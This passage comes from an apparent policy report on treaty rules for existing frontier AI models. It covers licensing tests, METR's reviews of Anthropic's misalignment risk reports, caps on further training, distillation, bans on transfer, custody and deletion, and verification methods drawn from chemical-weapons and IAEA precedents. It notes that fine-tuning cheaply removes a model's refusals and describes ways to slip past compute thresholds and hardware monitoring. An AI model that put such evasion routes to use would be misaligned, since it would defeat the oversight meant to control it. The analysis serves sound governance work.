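The measures contain no exception for services that companies had already built. Baidu, for example, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 but let only invited testers use it. It opened the service to everyone on 31 August, after the regulator cleared it and several competitors. A draft from April 2023 required an assessment before a service reached the public. The final Article 17 leaves out the word "before", but regulators have in practice treated clearance as a condition of public launch.

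In February 2024, a Chinese standards committee set pass marks for the assessment. A provider draws at least 1,000 questions at random from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a sample of harmless ones.

Pass marks like these make a reviewer's decision easy to justify, because anyone can repeat the count. They work for common faults such as insults or banned political content, but not for rare disasters. If a model answered 1,000 random questions without a failure, a reviewer could be 95% confident only that its failure rate was below about 0.3%. At ten million questions a day, that would still allow up to about 30,000 failures daily. For catastrophic risks, reviewers have to rely on arguments about what the model can do and how well its owner controls it.

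### Whether reviewers could justify a decision

METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed one such argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

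A licensing body could use this review to justify either granting or refusing a license. It would refuse if the owner had to prove that the model was safe, but approve if the reviewers had to show that it was dangerous or only had to go by their best guess. Who bears the burden of proof may therefore matter more than what the reviewers find. According to Scholefield and colleagues, Andrea Miotti and his co-author on a 2023 treaty draft would require developers to provide positive evidence of safety.

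That rule is sensible for a planned model, because refusing a licence takes away nothing that people already use. For existing models, it might turn the licence into a ban. Anthropic publishes long and detailed safety reports, and if its argument fell short, few other owners could expect to do better. Putting the whole burden on the reviewers would bring the licence close to an exemption.

A better rule would be to approve a model on the reviewers' best guess, but only for a year or so. This would suit models approved because their capabilities are limited. An existing model's weights stay the same unless the owner trains it further, so evidence of what it can't do stays valid longer than it would for a company's next model. Reviewers would still have to repeat the tests before each renewal, in case better software had made the model more capable.

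Reviewers might also be unable to publish their reasons. The October review relied only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, although it redacted nothing. METR had much more access for two documents published in November. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives the main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it was protecting information that could speed up other AI developers.

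The secrecy has a legitimate purpose, since licensing decisions that spread better training methods would undermine a treaty that limits training. But if State A's model were approved on secret evidence, State C would have to trust the reviewers. Reviewers from several states could read a confidential version of the decision, but each additional reviewer would make a leak more likely, and some would come from states whose developers would want the information.

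METR also has no power to withhold permission. In a May review, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low, but METR could not stop Anthropic from using the model. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR is too close to the company to be independent. Gyges quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. A treaty could give its reviewers legal authority and strict rules on conflicts of interest, but it would be harder to find reviewers who understand frontier models and have no ties to the few companies that build them.

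### Who should issue the licence

The two main candidates for reviewing existing models are a single international reviewer and national reviewers whose decisions other states recognise. An international reviewer could apply one method to every owner. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) shows that this is possible on a small scale. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in its pilot assessment of AI agents used inside the companies. But all four are American and took part voluntarily. A Chinese developer would be much less willing to give a foreign body such access, and so would an American one if some of the reviewers came from China.

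An international body could still favour the leading states' developers. Most of its specialists would come from those states, and some would hope to work for those developers later. If the governing council in the draft by Scher and colleagues made the final decision on licences, the United States or China could use its veto to protect one of its own companies. The body might also approve a doubtful model because it feared that the leading state would otherwise leave the treaty.

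National reviewers would have easier access and a legal system behind them, but they would also be more directly tempted to favour their own companies. In aviation, for example, the United States certified Boeing's 737 MAX in 2017 after leaving much of the work to Boeing employees, and other countries largely accepted the result. Two crashes then killed 346 people. China grounded the aircraft on 11 March 2019, two days before the United States did, and European regulators insisted on their own review before letting it fly again. Other countries had accepted American decisions because they trusted them, and rival states would start with much less trust in each other's decisions on AI. National reviewers might also be slow to recognise foreign licences, to keep competitors out of their markets.

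Some states with existing models might have no competent reviewer. In early 2025, Scholefield and colleagues listed AI safety institutes in the UK, the US, the EU, Japan, Singapore, France and Canada. Their list did not include China, Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, which all have developers with models above 10^24 FLOP. Their proposed treaty would connect such institutes in an international network with authority to pause development. To license existing models, the network would also need authority to pause their use.

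Robert Trager and colleagues propose that an international body certify each state's regulation instead of certifying individual developers. That would save a lot of work if there were hundreds of models, but State C would still depend on State A's regulator to judge A's most powerful model.

For the largest models, two reviews would probably work best. A's own reviewers would test the model, and a second team, drawn by lot from other states, would run its own tests on A's premises without taking a copy of the weights. Both teams would have to approve the licence. A reviewer from B might refuse A's model only to hurt a competitor, so a disagreement should go to an international appeal panel instead of automatically blocking the licence. For smaller models, one national review would be enough, as long as other states could demand a second one when they had evidence of a problem.

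## Limiting what may be done with an existing model

A treaty can let an owner keep a model, with or without a licence, and still restrict what anyone does with it. Negotiators could limit further training or use, forbid transfer, put the weights in custody or order their deletion. All of these measures work much better when the weights are secret than when anyone can download them.

### The cap on further training

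The draft by Scher and colleagues does not restrict ordinary use of an existing model, but it treats any later training as post-training, which it caps at 10^23 FLOP per run. The owner of a model trained with 10^26 FLOP could therefore use it indefinitely and fine-tune it with up to a thousandth of that compute per run.

The draft defines a "training run" as any process that optimises a model's weights, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked). Runs below 10^22 FLOP need no permission. For larger runs, the owner's state must report the run in advance, give the treaty's technical body access to the code and data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. These runs may use only techniques on an approved list.

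Scher and colleagues chose this rule because they think governments can't stop people from using published weights but can stop them from modifying the weights heavily, which requires many chips for a long time. By their figures, 16 H100s, the most anyone could keep outside a monitored facility, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. An owner could therefore use up the whole allowance of 10^23 FLOP in about ten weeks without an inspector noticing, but would need seven months to do three times as much. The cap is probably about as low as inspectors could enforce.

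A cap of 10^23 FLOP restricts some models far more than others. In the three-state example, it equals 2% of the computation used to train State C's largest model, 0.2% for State B's and 0.02% for State A's. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, report that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. C could therefore continue ordinary fine-tuning, while A could make only small adjustments. Pistillo and Villalobos also mention a technique that greatly improved a language model using 0.1% to 1% of its pre-training computation. Applying it to C's model would stay within the cap, but applying it to A's would take at least five times the computation allowed.

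The cap does little to prevent misuse. Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-405B on ten million tokens, which is more than enough to remove most of its refusals, takes about 2.4×10^19 FLOP, or 1/400 of the reporting threshold.

The cap is also oddly drafted, because it covers existing models of every size, including those far below the main threshold of 10^24 FLOP. A developer with an old 10^22 FLOP model could not add 5×10^23 FLOP to it, but could train a new model from scratch with more than that, which would waste electricity without improving safety.

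### Whether small runs add up

Article IV limits the compute used in each training run, but no clause limits the total across runs. A developer can stop training, save the weights, and resume from them later, with much the same result as training without a break. A hundred runs of 10^23 FLOP would add 10^25 FLOP of training to an existing model.

Two other provisions would make this difficult. Inspectors have to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP, so they could refuse the second or third in a series. Article VIII also restricts research into training methods designed to evade the thresholds. But a thousand runs just below 10^22 FLOP would add almost as much compute without needing approval. Those runs would take 20 years on 16 H100s, but a large data centre could finish them in days. Its inspectors would surely notice, but it is unclear whether they could object. They might argue that a chain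 of runs on the same weights is a single "computational process", the phrase the draft uses to define a run.

A lifetime budget would be much clearer. The treaty would give each registered model a fixed amount of further training, and every version descended from it would inherit whatever was left. Thousands of people independently make their own versions of an open-weight model, so the budget would have to apply separately to each line of descent. Developers can also merge several fine-tuned versions by averaging their weights, which sometimes combines their capabilities. The European Commission's guidelines count the computation used to produce all the merged weights, and a treaty should do the same.

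Negotiators would also need to decide which operations count toward the budget. In reinforcement learning, much of the computation goes into generating attempts at a task, and training may discard most of them. The Commission counts the computation used to generate private training data, including samples the developer discards. The draft by Scher and colleagues doesn't settle whether generating attempts would count. If it didn't, an owner could do far more reinforcement learning than the figure of 10^23 suggests.

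### When a modified model becomes a new one

Instead of capping further training, a treaty could set how much an existing model may change before it counts as new and loses its protection. The European Commission's guidelines contain a test of this kind. A company that modifies somebody else's model counts as the provider of the modified model if the modification took more than a third of the original training computation. If the company can't find out or estimate the original figure, the cutoff is a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is 10^25 FLOP for the most capable models.

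The Commission made the test relative because training on a given amount of data takes more computation for a large model than for a small one. A relative test is fair to people who modify small models, but in a treaty it would give the largest allowance to whoever already had the largest model. A third of the computation used to train State A's model is about 1.7×10^26 FLOP, or 17 times the biggest new run that the example treaty would permit.

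Pistillo and Villalobos suggest a lower figure, 15%, as the point at which American regulators should start counting fine-tuning towards a threshold. They derive it from published data on how a language model's prediction error falls as training computation grows. The error varies by about 1% between otherwise similar runs, so they look for a fall of 2%, which is unlikely to be chance. In those data the error falls in proportion to computation raised to the power of 0.15, so the necessary increase is:

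0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144, or 14.4% more computation

This is the smallest detectable improvement in general ability. An owner could improve a model at one thing, such as mathematics, with much less compute. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a fixed amount instead. Fine-tuning a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have created a new regulated model if the fine-tuning used at least 3×10^25 FLOP and cost more than $10 million.

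The strictest test counts all the computation in a model's history, as Anthony Aguirre's running total does. A full count would include the computation behind any model that generated some of the training data, and behind the models used to make that one. Nobody has records that complete, because the web is full of text of unknown origin. Drafters could make the count manageable by ignoring text from before a fixed date, chosen early enough that models had written very little of it.

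The table shows how much further training each test would allow under the example treaty, which bans new training above 10^25 FLOP.

| Test | State A's model (5×10^26) | State B's model (5×10^25) | State C's model (5×10^24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap (Scher and colleagues) | 10^23 per run | 10^23 per run | 10^23 per run |
| One third of the original (European Commission) | 1.7×10^26 | 1.7×10^25 | 1.7×10^24 |
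| 15% of the original (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 7.5×10^25 | 7.5×10^24 | 7.5×10^23 |
| Whole history counts towards 10^25 | None | None | 5×10^24 |

Suppose A's developer wants to spend 10^24 FLOP on making its model better at writing software. The fixed cap forbids this because the run is ten times the limit. The one-third test permits it, and the model keeps its old status, because the run is only 0.2% of the original training compute. The history test forbids it because the model's entire training would total 5.01×10^26 FLOP. If C's developer wants to do the same, the fixed cap still forbids the run and the one-third test still permits it, but the history test also permits it because C's total would be only 6×10^24 FLOP.

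Counting a model's whole training history best fits the logic of a compute threshold, but it would stop A from correcting even a small fault in its model. Adding a fixed allowance would solve this. Any model could receive further training until its total reached the threshold, and a model already above the threshold could receive a further 10^23 FLOP over its lifetime. This would also remove the oddity about small old models. The one-third test looks unsuitable for a treaty because the Commission designed it to decide who must do the paperwork for a modified model, and expected few modifications to reach it.

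### GPT-5 and the EU's cutoff

The Commission's one-third test doesn't apply to a model's original developer. Under the guidelines, a model's life begins at the start of its large pre-training run, and the developer's later changes don't make it a new model. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) notes that earlier working documents had applied the one-third limit to original developers too. The firm sees an argument that a developer can now modify an old model after the cutoff date and keep its extra time to comply, unless it carries out a new large pre-training run.

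*Modified GPAI Models, EU AI Act* (2025), which another law firm, Simmons & Simmons, published shortly before the guidelines, went further and argued that every modified version of an old model should share the delay, whoever made it. The firm thought it would be absurd to regulate a minor tweak while the whole original model was still exempt. It also argued that a customer who fine-tuned a model couldn't explain its changes to the architecture if the developer had not yet documented the original. A treaty with a register of existing models would avoid most of this documentation problem.

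The EU can be lenient with original developers because they remain responsible for the model and will have to comply by August 2027 anyway. The same rule would be a serious mistake in a treaty, because original developers have the most chips and expertise and now get much of their progress from post-training. They could improve an exempt model for years without starting a new pre-training run.

OpenAI's GPT-5, which missed the cutoff by five days, shows how hard the rule is to apply. According to the 2026 article *OpenAI's EU AI Act Statement Skips Training Data*, the news site Euractiv reported in August 2025 that GPT-5 appeared to lack the training data summary and copyright policy that the Act requires. Uuk (2025), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter*, also reported concerns about the model's compliance. Shortly before the Commission's enforcement powers began, the 2026 article found that OpenAI's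 help page on the Act still had no link to a summary.

Under the guidelines, whether GPT-5 is a new model depends on its pre-training. The critics assumed it was new because it was released after the cutoff. If OpenAI built it on a base model that it was already selling in Europe, GPT-5 may be a later stage of an old model, and OpenAI would have until August 2027 to comply. If OpenAI pre-trained it afresh, the obligations applied from the day of its release. Outsiders can't tell which happened from the product's name or behaviour, and the Commission doesn't appear to have published a decision.

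A treaty could avoid such a dispute by making the developer prove that a modified model came from a registered one. To claim protection, the developer would have to identify the registered weights and show inspectors the training that turned them into the modified model. The treaty would treat a model without that evidence as new.

### Gaining capability without a large training run

Pistillo and Villalobos describe several ways to make models more capable with less training computation than a threshold assumes. They warn that their estimates are rough because they come from experiments not designed to measure such savings.

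Distillation saves computation because the older model has already extracted useful patterns from enormous amounts of data, and its answers contain many of them in a form that is easier to learn. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate the saving at up to about tenfold, though in one set of experiments the best distilled models needed only 60% less computation, a 2.5-fold saving. If State C used 10^25 FLOP to distill State A's model into a new one, the result might perform like a model trained with between 2.5×10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. An exempt model would thus raise the capabilities of every new model below the threshold.

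They suggest that a regulator could either treat the new model as exceeding the threshold whenever its teacher does, or lower the threshold tenfold for distilled models. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, inspectors see all the training data for runs above 10^22 FLOP, so they might spot another model's outputs. But lagging states might not want inspectors to check for distillation, because it is one of the cheapest ways for C to catch up, and a ban on it would protect A's lead.

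Model expansion starts from an old model's weights and adds new, untrained ones. The larger network learns faster than it would from scratch because part of it is already trained. The estimated saving is 20% to 76%, depending on the method. The legal effect under a treaty could matter more, because A's developer could add a few layers to its exempt model, call the result a new AI, and claim the limit for new training instead of the much lower limit for post-training. To close this gap, a treaty needs the rule that the European Commission uses for its own threshold, which counts the computation behind any weights that a developer reuses to start a new model.

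Heavier inference means letting the model work on a problem for longer, or having it produce many answers and picking the best. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more computation on each request can substitute for about 100 times more training. The gains continue further for mathematics and coding. By that estimate, C's model could match A's on some tasks if C used up to 1,000 times the usual computation on each answer and A did not. This is far too expensive for a popular chatbot, but a government with a few important problems might pay for it. The remaining gains are probably smaller for recent models, which already use a lot of computation per request.

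Pistillo and Villalobos would count unusually heavy inference towards the training threshold. This rule is hard to apply to an existing model, since the model's legal status would change with every user's settings. If negotiators are worried about heavy inference, they would do better to limit the model's use directly.

### Limits on use

A treaty could forbid using a model for certain tasks, such as AI research or work on weapons, or it could limit how much anyone uses the model. A limit on the amount of use is easier to check. Inspectors would compare the weights on a group of chips with the registered fingerprint and count the chips running the model. Enforcing a ban on particular tasks requires someone to read and judge the requests.

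Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new AI than that nobody is using an old one for something dangerous. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Inspectors could therefore require slow cables, which allow a data centre to run models but not to train large ones. Slow cables cannot, however, allow medical research while blocking work on a biological weapon. AI companies already screen requests for signs of such work, but Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone knows how thorough this screening is.

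The developer of a closed model sees every request that passes through its service, so a treaty could require it to refuse some tasks, keep records and admit auditors. Governments would be harder to restrict than companies, because the draft allows foreign inspectors less physical access to facilities that matter for national security. A rival would most expect A to misuse its model at those facilities.

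Like a licence, limits on the use of an open-weight model would reach only large services. Anyone may keep 16 H100s privately, which could run two copies of Llama 3.1-405B. That is enough for a small group with bad intentions, but not for a research programme that needs thousands of copies working at once.

### A ban on transfer

A transfer ban would prevent the owner of an existing model from selling, lending or publishing the weights. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires 14 days' notice and approval for any transfer of AI chips but has no such rule for weights. Scher and colleagues may have seen little need for one while they regarded existing models as safe. Arms control treaties usually include a ban of this kind. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids nuclear-weapon states to transfer their weapons to anyone, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar clause.

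A transfer ban matters most for closed models, because publication can't be undone. Without a ban, A's developer could publish its model the day after the treaty took effect, and every limit on its use would become almost useless. The ban would need an exception for moving weights between the owner's own data centres, and it would achieve little unless the owner also had to protect the weights from theft.

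Lagging states such as C would have good reason to dislike a ban on transferring the weights. C would have promised not to train a model like A's, and now it could not buy one either. A could offset this by selling C guaranteed access to the model while keeping the weights. C would then rely on A to keep providing access, so the treaty would have to specify when A may cut it off.

A ban on transfer mostly comes too late for weights that are already public. Governments could order large websites to take the files down, which would make the models less convenient to get and discourage people from sharing modified versions. But a determined person could still get a copy from someone who already has one.

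### Custody and deletion

Custody takes the weights out of the owner's sole control without destroying them. The owner could encrypt the weights and divide the key, so that nobody could open them without the parts held by the home government and an international body. Inspectors might release the key inside a monitored facility for approved work, which would keep the model useful, or they might keep the weights sealed.

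Custody is attractive because it is reversible. The owner could get the model back if reviewers later found it safe or the treaty collapsed, so A would find custody much easier to accept than deletion. Its rivals would see reversibility as a weakness if the weights were stored in A's own territory, since A might break the encryption or force the custodians to cooperate. Storing the weights in a third country would reassure the rivals, but A would then worry about theft.

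Deletion gives the other states more warning if A breaks its promises, but only about two months more unless the treaty also controls A's chips. A would still have its data, code and engineers. With 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips at 40% of their peak, it could repeat a 5×10^26 FLOP run in about 58 days. If the model were kept in custody instead, A could seize it and be running it again the same afternoon. The extra two months are useful if inspectors already watch the chips closely, because they would probably see the new run start.

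Neither measure works on an open-weight model, because only law-abiding owners would give up their copies. Deletion would end most of the model's useful, visible work but not its secret uses.

### Withdrawal under the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, is the best precedent for making every owner give up what it has. Each party must declare any chemical weapons it already has and destroy them under inspection, just as the Washington treaty made navies scrap ships they had already built. The Convention also covers production facilities. Scher and colleagues note that states declared 97 of them and that most are verifiably gone.

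Destroying chemical weapons took far longer than the drafters of the Chemical Weapons Convention planned. The treaty gave states ten years, with a possible extension of five. They had to destroy 1% of their most dangerous weapons within three years, 20% within five and 45% within seven. Eight states declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023, 11 years after the last date the treaty allowed. Destruction was slow mostly because it was hard to burn or neutralise the agents safely near towns. Deleting an AI model takes minutes, so a treaty on AI models would need to allow time only for customers to switch and for inspectors to prepare.

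Stages would still be useful because they let states see each other comply before giving up everything. In the example, A could withdraw its 5×10^26 FLOP model first. If A had kept a smaller model, A and B would then have models of about the same size and could withdraw them together. A would take the first risk, so it would probably ask for inspections in B before it started.

The Convention treats some old weapons more mildly. Its category of "old chemical weapons" has two parts:

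- Weapons made before 1925 count as toxic waste. The state declares them, inspectors confirm their age, and the state disposes of them under its own law.
- Weapons made between 1925 and 1946 qualify only if they have deteriorated so much that nobody could use them. The state must still destroy them, but the treaty's executive council may relax the timetable.

The drafters required proof that the newer shells were harmless but accepted the older ones on age alone. An AI treaty could do the same. Models from before, say, 2023 could stay in use once their age was verified. Later models above the threshold would have to be tested and shown to be no more capable than models anyone may lawfully train. The comparison is limited because model weights don't deteriorate with age as shells do.

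Another clause deals with weapons that are hard to recover. A state may leave chemical weapons where they are if it buried them on its territory before 1977 or dumped them at sea before 1985. Both dates are well before the treaty, so nobody could bury or dump new weapons to qualify for the exemption. Exempting only model weights that were public before talks began would follow the same logic. Recovering published weights is just as impractical as recovering these weapons, but leaving them is more dangerous because they are easy to download, while almost nobody can reach a shell on the seabed.

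States accepted the duty to destroy their chemical weapons partly because the weapons had become less useful to the largest owners, which had nuclear weapons and good conventional forces. It would be much harder to get states to accept the same duty for AI models, because a leading state's best model is one of its most useful possessions. The Convention has also failed seriously at least once. Syria gave up its declared stockpile in 2014, but international investigators found that its forces used sarin again in 2017. A government could hide a copy of a model far more easily than a store of nerve agent, so other states would want proof that no copy remained before they deleted their own models.

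## Checking that a model was trained before the cutoff

Whatever rules a treaty sets for existing models, inspectors will have to watch for two kinds of false declaration. An owner might present a new model as an old one to get milder treatment, or leave an old model off its declaration to avoid a review or a limit. Inspectors can catch a disguised new model by examining it, but to show that nothing was left out, they would have to account for every model the owner ever trained. Nuclear inspectors also distinguish correct declarations from complete ones, and they find completeness much harder to establish.

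### Declaring models and depositing fingerprints

Both checks start from a baseline declaration, a list of what a state has on a given date. Scher and colleagues require one for AI chips, with the location, type, quantity and serial numbers of each large group and an update at least every 90 days. That register covers hardware, not models. A register of models could work like this:

1. Each developer lists every model above the threshold, released or not, and its government adds any models of its own.
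2. For each model, the owner records the training computation, the method of calculating it, the dates of training, the data centre, and any earlier model it came from.
3. The owner saves the weights in an agreed file format and calculates the file's fingerprint.
4. By the cutoff date, the owner deposits the fingerprint with the treaty body and the other states, which each record when they received it.
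5. The owner keeps the weights, the code, the data records and the checkpoints for later inspection.

SHA-256, a standard fingerprinting method, turns a file of any length into a 64-character code. Nobody has a practical way to recover the weights from the code or to make a different file that matches it. Rivals can therefore hold the code without learning anything about the model. Years later, an inspector can recalculate the code from the owner's file and compare it with the deposited one. Depositing codes from two unrelated methods would protect the register if somebody broke one of them.

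A match proves that these exact weights existed by the date of deposit, but it doesn't show how the owner trained the model. If State A declared 5×10^25 FLOP for a model that took 5×10^26, the fingerprint would still match. A match also doesn't show that State A has no other models.

Setting the cutoff date in the past is otherwise the best way to prevent a rush to train models before it, but it makes fingerprints much less useful, because a fingerprint deposited today proves only that the weights exist today. For open-weight models, inspectors can compare the declared weights with dated copies that other people downloaded. For closed models, they could rerun customers' prompts from before the cutoff on the declared weights and see how closely the answers match the ones customers saved. A model that gives accurate details of events after the cutoff must have had later training, but a new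 model could also lack that information.

Governments that want an early cutoff should therefore collect fingerprints on the day they announce talks, before they have agreed on anything else. Developers could also start on their own. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) suggests that responsible companies publish fingerprints of their training records, but notes that this would not prove they had trained nothing else.

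### Records for later training

Any post-training changes a model's fingerprint. Changing a single weight produces an unrelated fingerprint, so an inspector can't tell from two fingerprints whether the models are nearly identical. If State A's developer corrected a safety fault in its exempt model, the corrected version would not match any entry on the register. Rounding the weights to make the model cheaper to run would have the same effect.

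Each new version therefore needs its own entry, with its fingerprint, the fingerprint of the version it came from, the data and code, the computation used and the date. Inspectors could then trace it back to the weights deposited before the cutoff, and add up the computation used at each step to see whether the owner had exceeded its allowance.

They could also check the entry by repeating the later training. A run of 10^23 FLOP, the most that the draft by Scher and colleagues allows, would take about three days on 1,000 H100 chips at 40% of their peak speed. Repeating the original training of A's 5×10^26 FLOP model on the same chips would take 40 years.

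### Checking a long run by repeating parts of it

Shavit proposes repeating only short stretches of the training. The developer hands over a training transcript, which contains the data in the order it was used, the code and settings, and the checkpoints. An inspector loads one checkpoint, trains it on the data listed next, and checks whether the result is close to the following checkpoint. It won't be identical, because chips introduce small random differences.

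Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, add a test that needs less compute and relies on a model's tendency to memorise what it has just seen. A checkpoint trained on the listed data should predict that data better than similar text it never saw. They tested this on GPT-2, a small language model with 124 million weights, saving a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. Using only 1% of the data, they could detect checkpoints that hadn't been produced by training, and even small amounts of listed data that the developer had skipped. The memorisation test missed undeclared extra data, which they detected by repeating the suspicious stretches of training.

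Without any repeated training, the tests use about 1.3% of the original computation. For A's model that is 6.5×10^24 FLOP, or about six months on 1,000 H100s, so inspectors would probably have to test a smaller sample. The method can also miss small additions of data, including data that plants a hidden behaviour. The largest model in the experiments had a billion weights, and although memorisation grew stronger with size, the results may not carry over unchanged to a frontier model.

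Choi and colleagues want developers to calculate the random starting weights and the order of the data from a fingerprint of the data set before training begins. Changing a single item in the data set afterward would change the order completely, and it would no longer fit the checkpoints. This makes it extremely hard to invent a second transcript that leads to the same model. Developers of existing models didn't follow this rule, so inspectors can check that an old transcript is consistent with the weights, but not that it is the only transcript that fits.

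The rule doesn't work for reinforcement learning either, because the model generates much of its data during training and nobody can specify that data in advance. This matters more now than in 2023 because developers rely on reinforcement learning for much of their post-training.

Many old transcripts will also be incomplete, because a full checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes and developers have good reason to delete most of them once the model is finished. Even a perfect transcript can show how a model was trained but not when, since the same training gives much the same result in any year. To date a run, inspectors would need other evidence, such as invoices for rented chips, the data centre's job logs, dated backups and engineers' memories.

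### Accounting for past chip use

A training transcript covers one declared model. To find out whether the owner trained others, inspectors would have to account for the rest of its computing time. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes the ideal version of this accounting, in which a developer provides verified receipts for every job and shows that they add up to the full capacity of its data centres. If no capacity is missing and no job contributed to a forbidden run, then no such run took place.

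Nobody issued such receipts for past years, and even small gaps in a site's logs matter. A site with 100,000 H100s running at 40% of peak performs about 1.3×10^27 FLOP in a year. If its logs accounted for 95% of that, the remaining 5% would be enough to train six models at a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Failed jobs and poor record-keeping might explain the gap, but inspectors could not rule out that the site had trained such models.

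Electricity records would be of limited help. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much hidden computation is possible given a record of power use. For Nvidia's A100 chip, the worst case was hidden computation equal to 116% of the declared capacity, so the record alone could exclude almost nothing. The figure fell to 5.9% when inspectors could also repeat the declared work under observed conditions and the other assumptions were at their strictest. Old electricity bills are much cruder than the measurements in that study.

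Better tools are being developed, but they will mostly help with future runs. Shavit proposes that chips save fingerprints of the weights in their memory at random moments, which inspectors could match to declared transcripts. Many chips already sold lack the necessary security features, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that this kind of logging was one to five years away. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data that enters and leaves a group of chips, but not a way to find undeclared chips. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), most of the mechanisms best suited to a treaty still need research, and the mechanisms ready now are of limited use for one.

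People can describe past events that no device recorded. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) sets out six ways to verify an AI agreement, three of which rely on whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies. These three need relatively little preparation. A frontier training run involves many engineers, so inspectors could interview them separately and compare their accounts with the logs. How well this works depends on how many people knew about a model and how loyal they are to its owner.

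Inspectors also need to know where the chips were. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, hundreds of thousands to millions have no known owner. Satellites reliably find data centres with more than about 10,000 H100s, but a site of that size could train a model using 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

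### The IAEA in South Africa

When South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had to check a declaration about the past. South Africa listed its nuclear material and facilities as of 30 September that year. Other governments had long suspected South Africa of having a weapons programme, and the IAEA's member states asked the agency to verify that the list was complete.

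Inspectors in South Africa concentrated on a pilot plant that had made highly enriched uranium, the material for bombs, between 1978 and 1989. They first compared the uranium-235 that went into the plant with the amount in the enriched product and the waste combined. The two should be equal, because an enrichment plant only sorts uranium, but they didn't match there or at a second plant. IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) suggests that poor measurement may explain the gap, because the waste was worth little and managers had no formal programme for measuring it. In PNNL's *Estimating HEU Production in South Africa*, an inspector recalls that nearly all the material was in the waste, which the staff had simply hauled away.

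The inspectors therefore also worked out how much the plant could have produced. South Africa first offered operating records, which the inspectors considered insufficient, and then added accounts, import figures and electricity use since 1980. It had to keep records for only five years, but many went back to the mid-1970s. The inspectors checked a random sample, studied the periods when output had changed, and tested the uranium. In September 1992 they reported "no evidence" that the list of material or facilities was incomplete.

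Six months later, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built nuclear weapons and dismantled them. It had built six and part of a seventh. The state had melted down the uranium and returned it to its Atomic Energy Corporation ten days before the inspection agreement took effect, so the list included the uranium but didn't show that it had come from weapons. Inspectors had visited the planned test site in 1992 and correctly found no sign of a nuclear test, but their report doesn't mention the two test shafts there.

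The IAEA added weapons specialists to the team, according to a history of the inspection by von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, three current and former IAEA officials. The enlarged team went through many thousands of records, interviewed senior staff and traced the bomb uranium from one agency to the other and back. The team could not check everything, because officials had finished destroying the programme's technical documents the day before de Klerk's speech. No records existed of the first device's dismantling or of the ordinary uranium used in experiments.

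In *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993), the IAEA found it "reasonable to conclude" that the declared amount of highly enriched uranium matched what South Africa's pilot plant could have made. The gap in that plant's uranium balance had shrunk substantially, but the gap at a second plant was still unexplained. According to the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*, the IAEA's statement for 2010 was the first to include South Africa among the states where the agency saw no sign of undeclared material or activities. By then South Africa had accepted the agency's stricter inspection rules.

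An AI inspectorate could use similar evidence:

| South African evidence | What it helped to establish | Nearest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Operating logs and electricity use | How much bomb material the plant could have made | Job logs and power records |
| Balance of uranium-235 | Whether any material was missing | Chip capacity minus declared jobs |
| Transfer records between agencies | That the bomb uranium had come back | Logs of who copied the weights |
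| Interviews with staff | When the programme ran and how large it was | Interviews with engineers |

The comparison with South Africa is weakest for the transfer records, because a model's weights, unlike uranium, can be copied. South Africa had also given up its programme and wanted people to believe it, whereas State A would be trying to keep its models. Even though South Africa cooperated and had only two enrichment plants, inspectors needed two years to reach a cautious conclusion about the main plant.

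The case still supports ordering AI developers to preserve training logs and remaining checkpoints as soon as talks begin, long before governments agree on who may read them. This would cost little, and inspectors succeeded largely because somebody had kept old records that the rules allowed them to destroy.

### Declaring unreleased models

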